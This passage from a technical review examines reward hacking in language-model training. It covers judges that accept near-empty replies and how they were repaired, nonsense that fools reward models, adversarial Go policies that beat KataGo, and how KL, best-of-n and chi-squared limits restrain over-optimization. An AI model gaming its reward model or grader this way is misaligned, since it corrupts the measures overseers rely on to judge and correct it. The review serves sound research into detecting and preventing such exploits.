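| Qwen2.5-7B, trained as a judge with the repair | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Newer models have since replaced all of these, but the results show that size does not protect a judge from exploits. Within the Qwen family, the smallest model accepted the fewest empty replies, though its judgments were otherwise poor. Models with 7 to 14 billion weights judged well and had low error rates, but the error rates rose again in the largest models.

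Zhao and colleagues suspect that a large judge solves the question itself and then compares the correct answer with its own solution instead of with the response. In support of this explanation, removing the question from the judge's instructions lowered the large Qwen judge's average acceptance rate from 87.6% to zero on grade-school arithmetic and from 78.7% to 2.8% on harder competition problems. The rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on one set of general reasoning questions, where a judge often needs the question to tell whether two answers agree. Asking judges to reason step by step and taking a majority vote lowered the large Qwen judge's average rate to 50.9% but raised the 7-billion-weight model's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

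Zhao and colleagues repaired the judge by adding examples of the exploit to its training data. They had a language model write solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labeled these sentences as wrong answers. They then trained a new judge on these and 160,000 ordinary examples. None of the ten test replies appeared in the added data, so the judge had to generalize from similar openings. The additions hardly changed the judge's agreement with people, which was 0.90 with them and 0.91 without, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

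The last three rows of the table show that ordinary training as a judge removed most of the weakness, and the added examples removed most of what was left. These rates measure resistance to a fixed list of replies. Training a fresh policy against the repaired judge would be a harder test, because training could search for any remaining weakness.

### Why policies reach some errors and not others

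Gradient search usually finds strings that are far too unlikely for a policy to sample. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) measures this by perplexity, which is higher for more surprising text. Strings from gradient-based attacks typically have a perplexity between 1 million and 100 million, while the judge-fooling strings that Li and colleagues consider plausible for a policy to write have a perplexity between 1 and 100.

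A five-token string with a perplexity of 1 million has a probability of (1/1,000,000)⁵, or 10⁻³⁰, so no training run would ever sample it. At a perplexity of 10, the probability is 1 in 100,000, and a long run would sample the string several times. At a perplexity of 100, the probability is 1 in 10 billion, so even some plausible strings would rarely turn up at the start of training.

Sampling is not the only obstacle. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that errors on sufficiently unlikely outputs hardly affect training even when the trainer computes the exact gradient, which takes every possible output into account. Their model has one prompt and a finite set of outputs. Each output y has a fixed list of features φ(y), and the policy's probability for y is proportional to

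exp(φ(y) · θ)

where θ contains the adjustable weights. Training follows the exact gradient of the average reward in extremely small steps.

Now suppose that one policy trains on the true reward and another on a flawed reward, both starting from the same weights. The rewards lie between −1 and 1 and differ only on a set of outputs Z, by at most Δ. Let B be the length of the longest feature list. If the initial probability of Z is at most

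2ε / (Δ · exp(10B²T))

then up to training time T, the two policies never differ by more than ε in the probability they give to any set of outputs. Training time here means the number of steps multiplied by the step size.

The proof uses the same multiplication by probability that slowed the exploit in the three-response example. If Z starts out very unlikely, it contributes almost nothing to the gradient, so its probability grows slowly and its contribution stays tiny. The two policies therefore follow nearly the same gradient while Z stays unlikely.

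The permitted probability shrinks quickly as training gets longer. If B = 1, the reward error is as large as possible (Δ = 2), and the permitted difference is one percentage point (ε = 0.01), then the initial probability of Z may be at most about 1 in 2 million at T = 1. The limit is about 10⁻¹⁵ at T = 3 and about 10⁻⁴³⁶ at T = 100. A small error can thus be harmless early in training and still matter later, as in the three-response example.

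A single string found by gradient search can be improbable enough to meet even the strictest of these limits. At a perplexity of 1 million, a 100-token string has a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰⁰. But the condition applies to the total probability of all the outputs on which the reward is wrong, and a reward model also makes mistakes on ordinary text. The theorem therefore gives reason to expect that a policy will not soon find a particular string of gibberish, but not that it will be slow to exploit a judge that accepts an opening sentence the policy already writes all the time.

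In the example of Mei and colleagues, a policy stayed near its second-best output for thousands of steps. Shang and colleagues prove that such a delay can be arbitrarily long if the middling output starts out much more likely than the best one. A bad output can cause the same delay if the reward model rates it as middling, so an error can be harmful without producing the highest score. Conversely, a reward model that underrates a mediocre output can speed up training by steering the policy away from it.

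A similar effect appeared in a real language model that had to meet two requirements at once, such as starting its response with a particular kind of word. When the model initially met one requirement much more often than the other, giving half of the reward for each could lead it to learn only the easier one, while rewarding it only for meeting both could teach it both. This did not happen in every case, so what a model learns doesn't depend only on how often it initially meets each requirement.

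The theorem leaves out much of what happens in practice. A language model trains on many prompts with shared weights, and its trainer estimates the gradient from samples. Some training methods also change how strongly they reinforce rare successes. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides by the standard deviation. If one response out of eight scores 1 and the others score 0, the successful response gets a normalized score of about 2.6. If half the group succeeds, each success gets a normalized score of 1. Once a rare exploit has appeared in a group, GRPO therefore reinforces it more strongly than a common success.

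Evidence from practice is also mixed. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each and asked which measure of a reward model's accuracy best predicted the improvement in the language model. If errors on unlikely outputs rarely matter, giving them less weight should improve the prediction, but it did not consistently do so. Ignoring errors in which every rejected response scored below the policy's average usually helped. Even then, the correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4, so these measures leave out much of what makes a reward model safe to train against.

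### Nonsense as a starting point

If policies write fluent exploits mainly because they start from fluent text, changing the starting point should change the exploits. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* tests this by applying a fixed scrambling to the policy's output, which turns ordinary language into nonsense before the reward model scores it. Training adjusts the policy's weights using only those scores, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

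The researchers tried two kinds of scrambling against two reward models, one built on Llama and the other on Qwen. The Llama-based model had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. The table shows average scores on 100 prompts held out from training. The reward models use different scales, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Response | Llama-based reward model | Qwen-based reward model |
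|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | 8.1 |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | −7.9 |
| Trained policy, one kind of scrambling | 33.6 | 16.9 |
| Trained policy, the other kind | 43.8 | 14.8 |

In the most successful case, all 800 nonsense responses scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Random tokens scored badly, so the reward models do not give high scores to all strange text. The scrambled policy also scored badly before training, averaging −18.2 from the Llama-based reward model, so it had to learn during training which kinds of nonsense score well.

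These results count against the idea that weight training alone keeps exploits mild. Training changed only the policy's weights, using a small learning rate and no gradient from the reward model, yet the policy ended up producing text as bizarre as anything an input attack produces. The scrambling had made nonsense the policy's normal output, so training could find the reward model's errors on nonsense. A control run on the same reward model without the scrambling would show more directly how much of the result depends on the starting point.

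Some of the exploits were also easy to miss with a limited search. The researchers scored one set of responses cut to different lengths. The first 1,792 tokens scored only about 7, well below GPT-5's average, and adding the final 256 raised the score above 30. Testing this reward model with short nonsense would have made it look much safer than it is.

People can recognize this kind of nonsense at a glance. Fluent exploits are harder to catch because a longer or more flattering answer can seem better even to a careful reader.

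### Absurd play that wins

Games offer a test without any scrambling, because every legal move is open to both players. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Adam Gleave and others trained policies to beat simulated humanoid robots that had learned by playing against copies of themselves. The attackers could often win by provoking small changes in their opponents' movements. But those opponents played below human level, so they may have been vulnerable because they lacked skill.

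Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) therefore chose a much stronger target in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo, which was the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory, and they capture stones by enclosing them. KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, then improves on these estimates by searching through possible continuations.

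The attacker was a network trained from random weights by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's weights or gradients. Because an untrained attacker would almost never beat KataGo at full strength, Wang and colleagues began with early, weaker versions and moved to stronger ones as the attacker improved. They also trained the attacker to predict details such as which player would control each point, so that it could learn from games it lost.

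The first successful attacker that Wang and colleagues trained won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after using 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's training. It scattered stones in a way that led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer play. When they added a rule that kept KataGo from passing too soon, the same attacker lost all 1,000 games.

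The researchers trained the attacker that FAR AI cites against the corrected program, using about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Its play is just as odd. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, often until one move before it loses the ring. The attacker won 97.3% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo far stronger than any person. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

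The attacker plays so badly that amateurs beat it easily, and it wins only because KataGo has a particular weakness. A Go expert on the team learned the attack from the game records and used it, without computer help, to beat a top-ranked KataGo program in more than 90% of games. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other programs share the weakness. The trained attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it had never played.

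These attackers relied on search as well as a policy gradient. Before each move, the attacker examined 600 possible continuations, using KataGo's own network to predict the replies, and it was trained to favor the moves that this search rated highly. A later attacker won 81% of its games with search but only 13% without it.

Besides their random start, the attackers had two advantages that a chatbot's policy usually lacks. No penalty held them close to normal play, and the weaker versions of KataGo let them improve gradually until they found the exploit.

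### Repairing the frozen network

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then resumed training the attacker, and it won 47% of games with a slightly different version of the same attack when the improved program searched 4,096 positions per move.

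Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first was KataGo's extra practice, which had continued for longer by then. The second was nine rounds of training KataGo to beat the latest attacker and then training the attacker to beat the new KataGo. For the third, they built a Go program around a vision transformer to find out whether KataGo's older type of image network had caused the weakness. They trained new attackers against the finished program in every case.

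| Defended program | Positions examined per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo with extra practice, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo with extra practice, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defense | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers in the table all used some form of the ring attack. Tseng and colleagues also found a different exploit of the December 2023 program, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. The attacker that used this exploit won 91% of games at 512 positions per move, after using 6% as much computation as KataGo, but it did less well when KataGo searched more.

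The defenses made attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games when the defended program searched 512 positions per move won only 4% when it searched 4,096, whereas the original attack on the undefended program had quickly become effective at higher levels of search. But the defended programs still failed against small variations that a person would handle just as easily. Defending against an attacker that had stopped learning was easy, and each round's program usually beat every earlier attacker but lost to the next one.

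The same could happen with reward models. The repaired judge of Zhao and colleagues is nearly immune to a list of empty replies, much as KataGo became immune to its original attacker. But a new policy trained against the frozen judge for long enough could find a variant, because training would reward it for doing so. Collecting many different exploits before freezing the judge might help, but finding them takes a lot of computation. In the nine rounds of Go training, the attacks took 18 times as much computation as the defenses, so Tseng and colleagues recommend looking for ways to produce a wide variety of attacks with less computation.

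## Does a divergence penalty limit a policy as a perturbation budget limits an attack?

A perturbation budget is a hard limit, whereas policy training usually has only a soft limit, the KL penalty. The penalty strongly discourages gibberish, because the reference model almost never produces it, but it discourages fluent exploits much less.

### The best policy under the penalty

For a single prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability that the reference model writes response y, and π(y) the probability that the policy writes it. The objective is

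maximize over π: Σ π(y)R(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

The second sum is the KL divergence. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best policy has a simple form. Since R(y) equals β log exp(R(y)/β), both terms fit under one sum:

−β Σ π(y) log[ π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β)) ]

Now let Z be the sum of π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) over all responses, and define

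π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Dividing by Z makes these probabilities add up to 1. The objective then equals

β log Z − β · KL(π, π*)

KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is π*. π* multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(R/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

In the earlier example, an ordinary response had a reward of 1, a good one 2 and an exploit 10. The table shows the best policy at three penalty strengths.

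| Response | Reference model | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 83.8% | 45.4% | 0.01% |
| Good | 9.99% | 15.3% | 13.7% | 0.01% |
| Exploit | 0.01% | 0.8% | 40.9% | 99.98% |

Unlike a perturbation budget, the penalty rules out a response only if the reference model gives it zero probability, and a language model gives almost every string at least a tiny probability. Whether the exploit dominates the policy's responses depends on the penalty coefficient β, and the change is abrupt. Halving β from 2 to 1 makes the exploit about 50 times as common. These results describe policies trained to convergence, and training may stop long before that.

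### What an exploit costs

Suppose the reference model writes an exploit with probability p, and training raises that probability to one half while leaving the relative frequencies of all other responses unchanged. The KL divergence is then

½ log(½ / p) + ½ log(½ / (1 − p)) ≈ ½ log(1/p) − 0.69

| Exploit | Probability p | Cost of using it half the time | Cost of using it every time |
|---|---|---|---|
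| Three tokens with a perplexity of 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 2.8 nats | 6.9 nats |
| Any response this likely | 1 in a million | 6.2 nats | 13.8 nats |
| Three tokens with a perplexity of 1 million | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 20.0 nats | 41.4 nats |

Multiplying these values by β converts them to units of reward. If all other responses score the same, the best policy uses the exploit half the time when the exploit scores about β log(1/p) higher. With β at 0.1, the fluent exploit in the first row needs an advantage of 0.69 and the gibberish in the last row needs 4.1, a gap that widens with length.

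In a real example from *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), a gradient-guided search found token sequences that the reward model Starling 7B-alpha scores highly. The best sequence had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama 2-chat. Using it in only 1% of responses would raise the divergence from Llama 2-chat by 13.35 nats and the average reward by less than 0.03. A policy could gain far more reward for the same divergence by producing its ordinary high-scoring responses more often.

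### Best-of-n sampling

A simpler way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which changes no weights. It draws n responses from the reference model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. To find its KL divergence, give each response a rank u between 0 and 1, the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher. A single draw is equally likely to have any rank, while the best of n has rank u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density:

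log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u) = log n − (n − 1)/n

The last step holds because log u averages −1/n for the best of n draws. The best of 1,000 responses is therefore about 5.9 nats from the reference model, and the best of 60,000 is about 10.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this common formula is only an upper bound on the divergence. The formula is accurate when the n draws rarely include the same response twice. If the reference model has just two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

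Best-of-n sampling resembles a perturbation budget in one respect, because it cannot make any response more than n times as likely. With n at 1,000, an exploit with a prior probability of one in a million appears in at most 0.1% of outputs, however high its score. But the same KL divergence can accompany very different amounts of exploitation. Best-of-1,000 sampling has a divergence of 5.9 nats from the original policy, and a policy aimed at that exploit could write it nearly half the time with the same divergence.

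### Averages and likely mistakes

A perturbation budget applies to every input separately, whereas policy training penalizes the average KL divergence over prompts. Suppose that on 1% of prompts a policy always gives an exploit that the reference model would give one time in a million, and that it behaves exactly like the reference model on the rest. Its divergence is 13.8 nats on the affected prompts but only 0.14 nats on average, so a developer who monitors the average could easily miss the exploit.

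The two limits also differ in what they measure. A perturbation budget limits distance from one particular input, such as the photograph of the pig. KL divergence measures how much more often the policy writes each response than the reference model does, rather than distance from any single response. A policy can therefore favor bad responses without diverging far if the reference model already writes them often. If 10% of the reference model's answers flatter the user, a policy that gives only those answers, in the same relative proportions, has a KL divergence of only log 10, or about 2.3 nats.

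*GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, derives the ratio of two outputs' probabilities under the best policy:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂)] × exp((R(y₁) − R(y₂)) / β)

When the reference model assigns two outputs equal probability, only the reward model's scores separate them. If the worse one scores higher, the penalty does not correct the mistake. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three outputs, in which the worst has a prior probability of 2% and the highest score. The reward model ranks the two common outputs correctly, so it looks reliable until training starts to favor the third. A policy that produces the worst output half the time has a divergence of only about 1.3 nats by the formula above.

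The reference model can also be wrong about what people would do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) considers a reference model trained to imitate a trusted person. Where the imitator is unsure, it gives some probability to actions the person would never take, and training can steer the policy toward those actions. The paper proposes a more pessimistic imitator, which withholds probability when it is unsure and asks for help. This makes the limit at least as strict as one based on the person's true behavior, but people may have to keep helping, and a tight limit may rule out every policy.

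### How true quality changes with KL

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the standard early measurements. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights instead. They had it label pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized GPT-3 policies, most of them with 1.2 billion weights, against the small models and tracked the gold model's score.

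In both methods the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for constants that depend on the reward model and the method, these curves fitted the results:

best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·log d)

The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Gao and colleagues chose the curve's form from results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models made the decline gentler. A policy with 6 billion weights reached its peak at nearly the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion.

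Reinforcement learning used much more KL than best-of-n sampling, both to improve and to over-optimize. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL to compare methods. Some changes to a policy add KL without affecting either score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behavior greatly. The two methods looked more alike when compared at the same score from the small reward model.

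The KL penalty did not help much in these experiments. At a given KL divergence, policies trained with a penalty got higher scores from the small reward model but not higher gold scores. The penalty only made the gold score level off sooner, as stopping training early would. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings, and they tested only one size of policy and reward model.

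*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the over-optimization curve from reinforcement learning also fits methods that learn directly from pairs of responses, without a separate reward model. So over-optimization doesn't require a separate frozen network.

A newer study asks how much KL a given amount of preference data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analyze an idealized case in which the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL limit of K, no method can improve the average reward by more than

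σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

Here p is the fraction of all responses relevant to a typical prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimization has no more information to use. Ten times as much data raises this threshold by only about 2.3 nats.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the best achievable gain depends on M, using a gold model with 70 billion weights, smaller reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. When the labels had no noise, the square root of log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Log M itself fit nearly as well, so the data support slow growth more firmly than the exact formula. The experiments used best-of-n sampling and reweighted samples from the reference model instead of training a policy. The theory also leaves out the kind of exploits that gradient search finds, because it assumes that rewards are independent across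 responses and that there are no systematic mistakes.

### When the reward model's errors have heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues asked whether a small KL divergence guarantees a good result. They write the reward model's score as true quality plus an error, and show that the answer depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if, for every t > 0,

exp(t·x) × (probability of a value above x) grows without limit as x grows

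A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential decline. If the reference model's scores are heavy-tailed, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average score with a KL divergence from the reference model arbitrarily close to zero.

The proof uses a policy that raises the probability of responses scoring above a threshold t to about 1/t. These responses add at least 1 to the average score, and raising t makes them rarer and higher-scoring. The table gives the resulting divergence in two cases. Before the change, the probability of a score above t is 1/t³ in the first case, which is a heavy tail, and e⁻ᵗ in the second, which is a light tail.

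| Threshold t | New probability | Cost with heavy tail | Cost with light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 nats | 0.67 nats |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 nats | 0.94 nats |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 nats | 0.99 nats |

With the heavy tail, the policy behaves like the reference model 99.9% of the time and still raises its average score by more than 1. If the high scores come from errors, true quality hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when people aim for it. A perturbation budget prevents the equivalent attack because it applies to each input, so an attacker can't use a very large perturbation on even a few inputs.

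If the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the best policy's true quality without limit. But independence is a strong assumption. If the reward model scores excellent and terrible responses perfectly and makes large errors only on mediocre ones, selecting for very high scores yields mediocre responses, even when the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality.

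Kwa and colleagues tested which case applies in practice by having the Starling reward model score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. The scores roughly followed a bell curve, which suggests light tails. The scores of 30,000 random token sequences were harder to interpret. Their gradient-guided search found no sequence with an enormous reward, but it covered only a tiny part of the possible text.

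These results do not explain the decline that Gao and colleagues observed, since light-tailed, independent errors should not cause it. Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably depend on quality, so that the features a reward model overrates also make responses worse. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain the success of RLHF. Bounding the reward prevents the heavy-tailed failure but can distort the goal when extreme outcomes matter, as in stock trading.

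### Chi-squared penalties

A steeper penalty could make rare exploits more expensive. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose the chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio of the two probabilities instead of its logarithm:

χ² = average over the policy's responses of [π(y)/π₀(y) − 1]

Their penalty uses the square root of χ². For a policy that uses an exploit half the time, the square root is about 16 when the exploit is three tokens with a perplexity of 10, and about 500 million when the perplexity is 1 million. The corresponding KL divergences are 2.8 and 20. In the heavy-tailed example, χ² is roughly t, so it grows as the KL divergence shrinks. If the tail were so heavy that the scores had infinite variance, χ² would shrink along with the KL divergence.

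Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the true reward and the reward model's score on the reference policy's behavior. With both gains in standard deviations,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [gain in score − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

If r is 0.8, χ² is 1 and the score has risen by 0.9, true quality has risen by at least 0.375. If r is only 0.4, the bound falls slightly below zero, so it no longer guarantees any improvement. Developers would have to estimate r, since they cannot observe the true reward directly. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) makes a mainly theoretical case for using χ² in training on preference data.

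The experiments compared penalties on a chatbot, whose true reward was a larger reward model's score, and on several simulated control tasks. In one control task, a policy gives insulin to patients with diabetes, and its flawed reward puts too much weight on cost. The table shows the median true reward at the best penalty strength tried.

| Training | Chatbot | Glucose control (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
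| Reference policy, no further training | 16.37 | −72.6 |
| No penalty | 9.16 | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | 16.81 | −73.4 |
| χ² penalty on actions | 16.94 | −74.8 |
| KL penalty on situations and actions | Same as on actions | −48.9 |
| χ² penalty on situations and actions | Same as on actions | −47.6 |

Having a penalty mattered far more than which divergence it used. For the chatbot, χ² beat KL by 0.13, which is less than the variation between KL runs. On glucose control, it mattered more whether the penalty covered the situations the policy reached as well as its actions. Slightly lower doses at each step barely change the distribution of actions, but over time they push patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single response, penalizing actions alone is equivalent to penalizing both actions and situations. The two could differ for language models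 that use tools or act over many turns.

The penalty's large benefit over training without one doesn't necessarily contradict Gao and colleagues. If a penalty acts like early stopping, it will look very useful compared with a run that continues well past its peak, but not compared with one that stops at the same KL divergence.

### Training without the penalty

Some recent training of reasoning models omits the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a reinforcement learning system for language models, has no KL term in its objective because long reasoning training moves the policy far from its starting point anyway. It rewards answers that match a known correct answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) keeps a KL term but notes that a policy can still move far from the reference model over thousands of steps. It adds that PPO's usual per-token KL penalty may discourage long responses. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) trained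 without the penalty because a second copy of the model did not fit in the memory of two graphics processors.

Removing the penalty sometimes makes little difference. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), a model with 1.7 billion weights averaged 53.4% accuracy on five tests after GRPO training with the penalty and 54.0% without it. These results are weak evidence about exploits of a learned reward model, because the reward here came from a program that checks answers, which leaves a policy fewer errors to find.

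In other cases, training fails without the penalty. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without it, and that a penalty coefficient of only 0.0001 prevented this. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that without a KL term, GRPO's errors increased during training when the reward came only at the end of a task. That term measured distance from a recent version of the policy, and the models started from random weights, so it stabilized the updates without holding the policy near human text.

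A penalty also doesn't prevent simple exploits. In the visual-spatial experiments, the model sometimes left its reasoning section empty and gave only an answer. When the researchers rewarded longer responses, the model sometimes added more empty sections to collect the extra reward.

Policy training can stay close to its starting point even without an explicit penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that when many policies solve a new task, reinforcement learning on a model's own responses tends to reach those with a small KL divergence from the original model. Training a model to imitate examples it didn't write can move it much further. This fits the earlier calculations, in which training mostly reinforced responses the policy already wrote. But the same tendency could favor a fluent exploit over a real solution if the exploit scores as well and is closer to the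 reference model.

Other restraints may work better than a KL penalty when the reward model is weak. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) penalizes steep gradients during training instead of distance from the reference model. After the strength of each method was tuned, this usually beat a KL penalty, and its advantage was larger when the reward model was less accurate. With the most accurate reward model, a KL penalty with a periodically reset reference model did slightly better.
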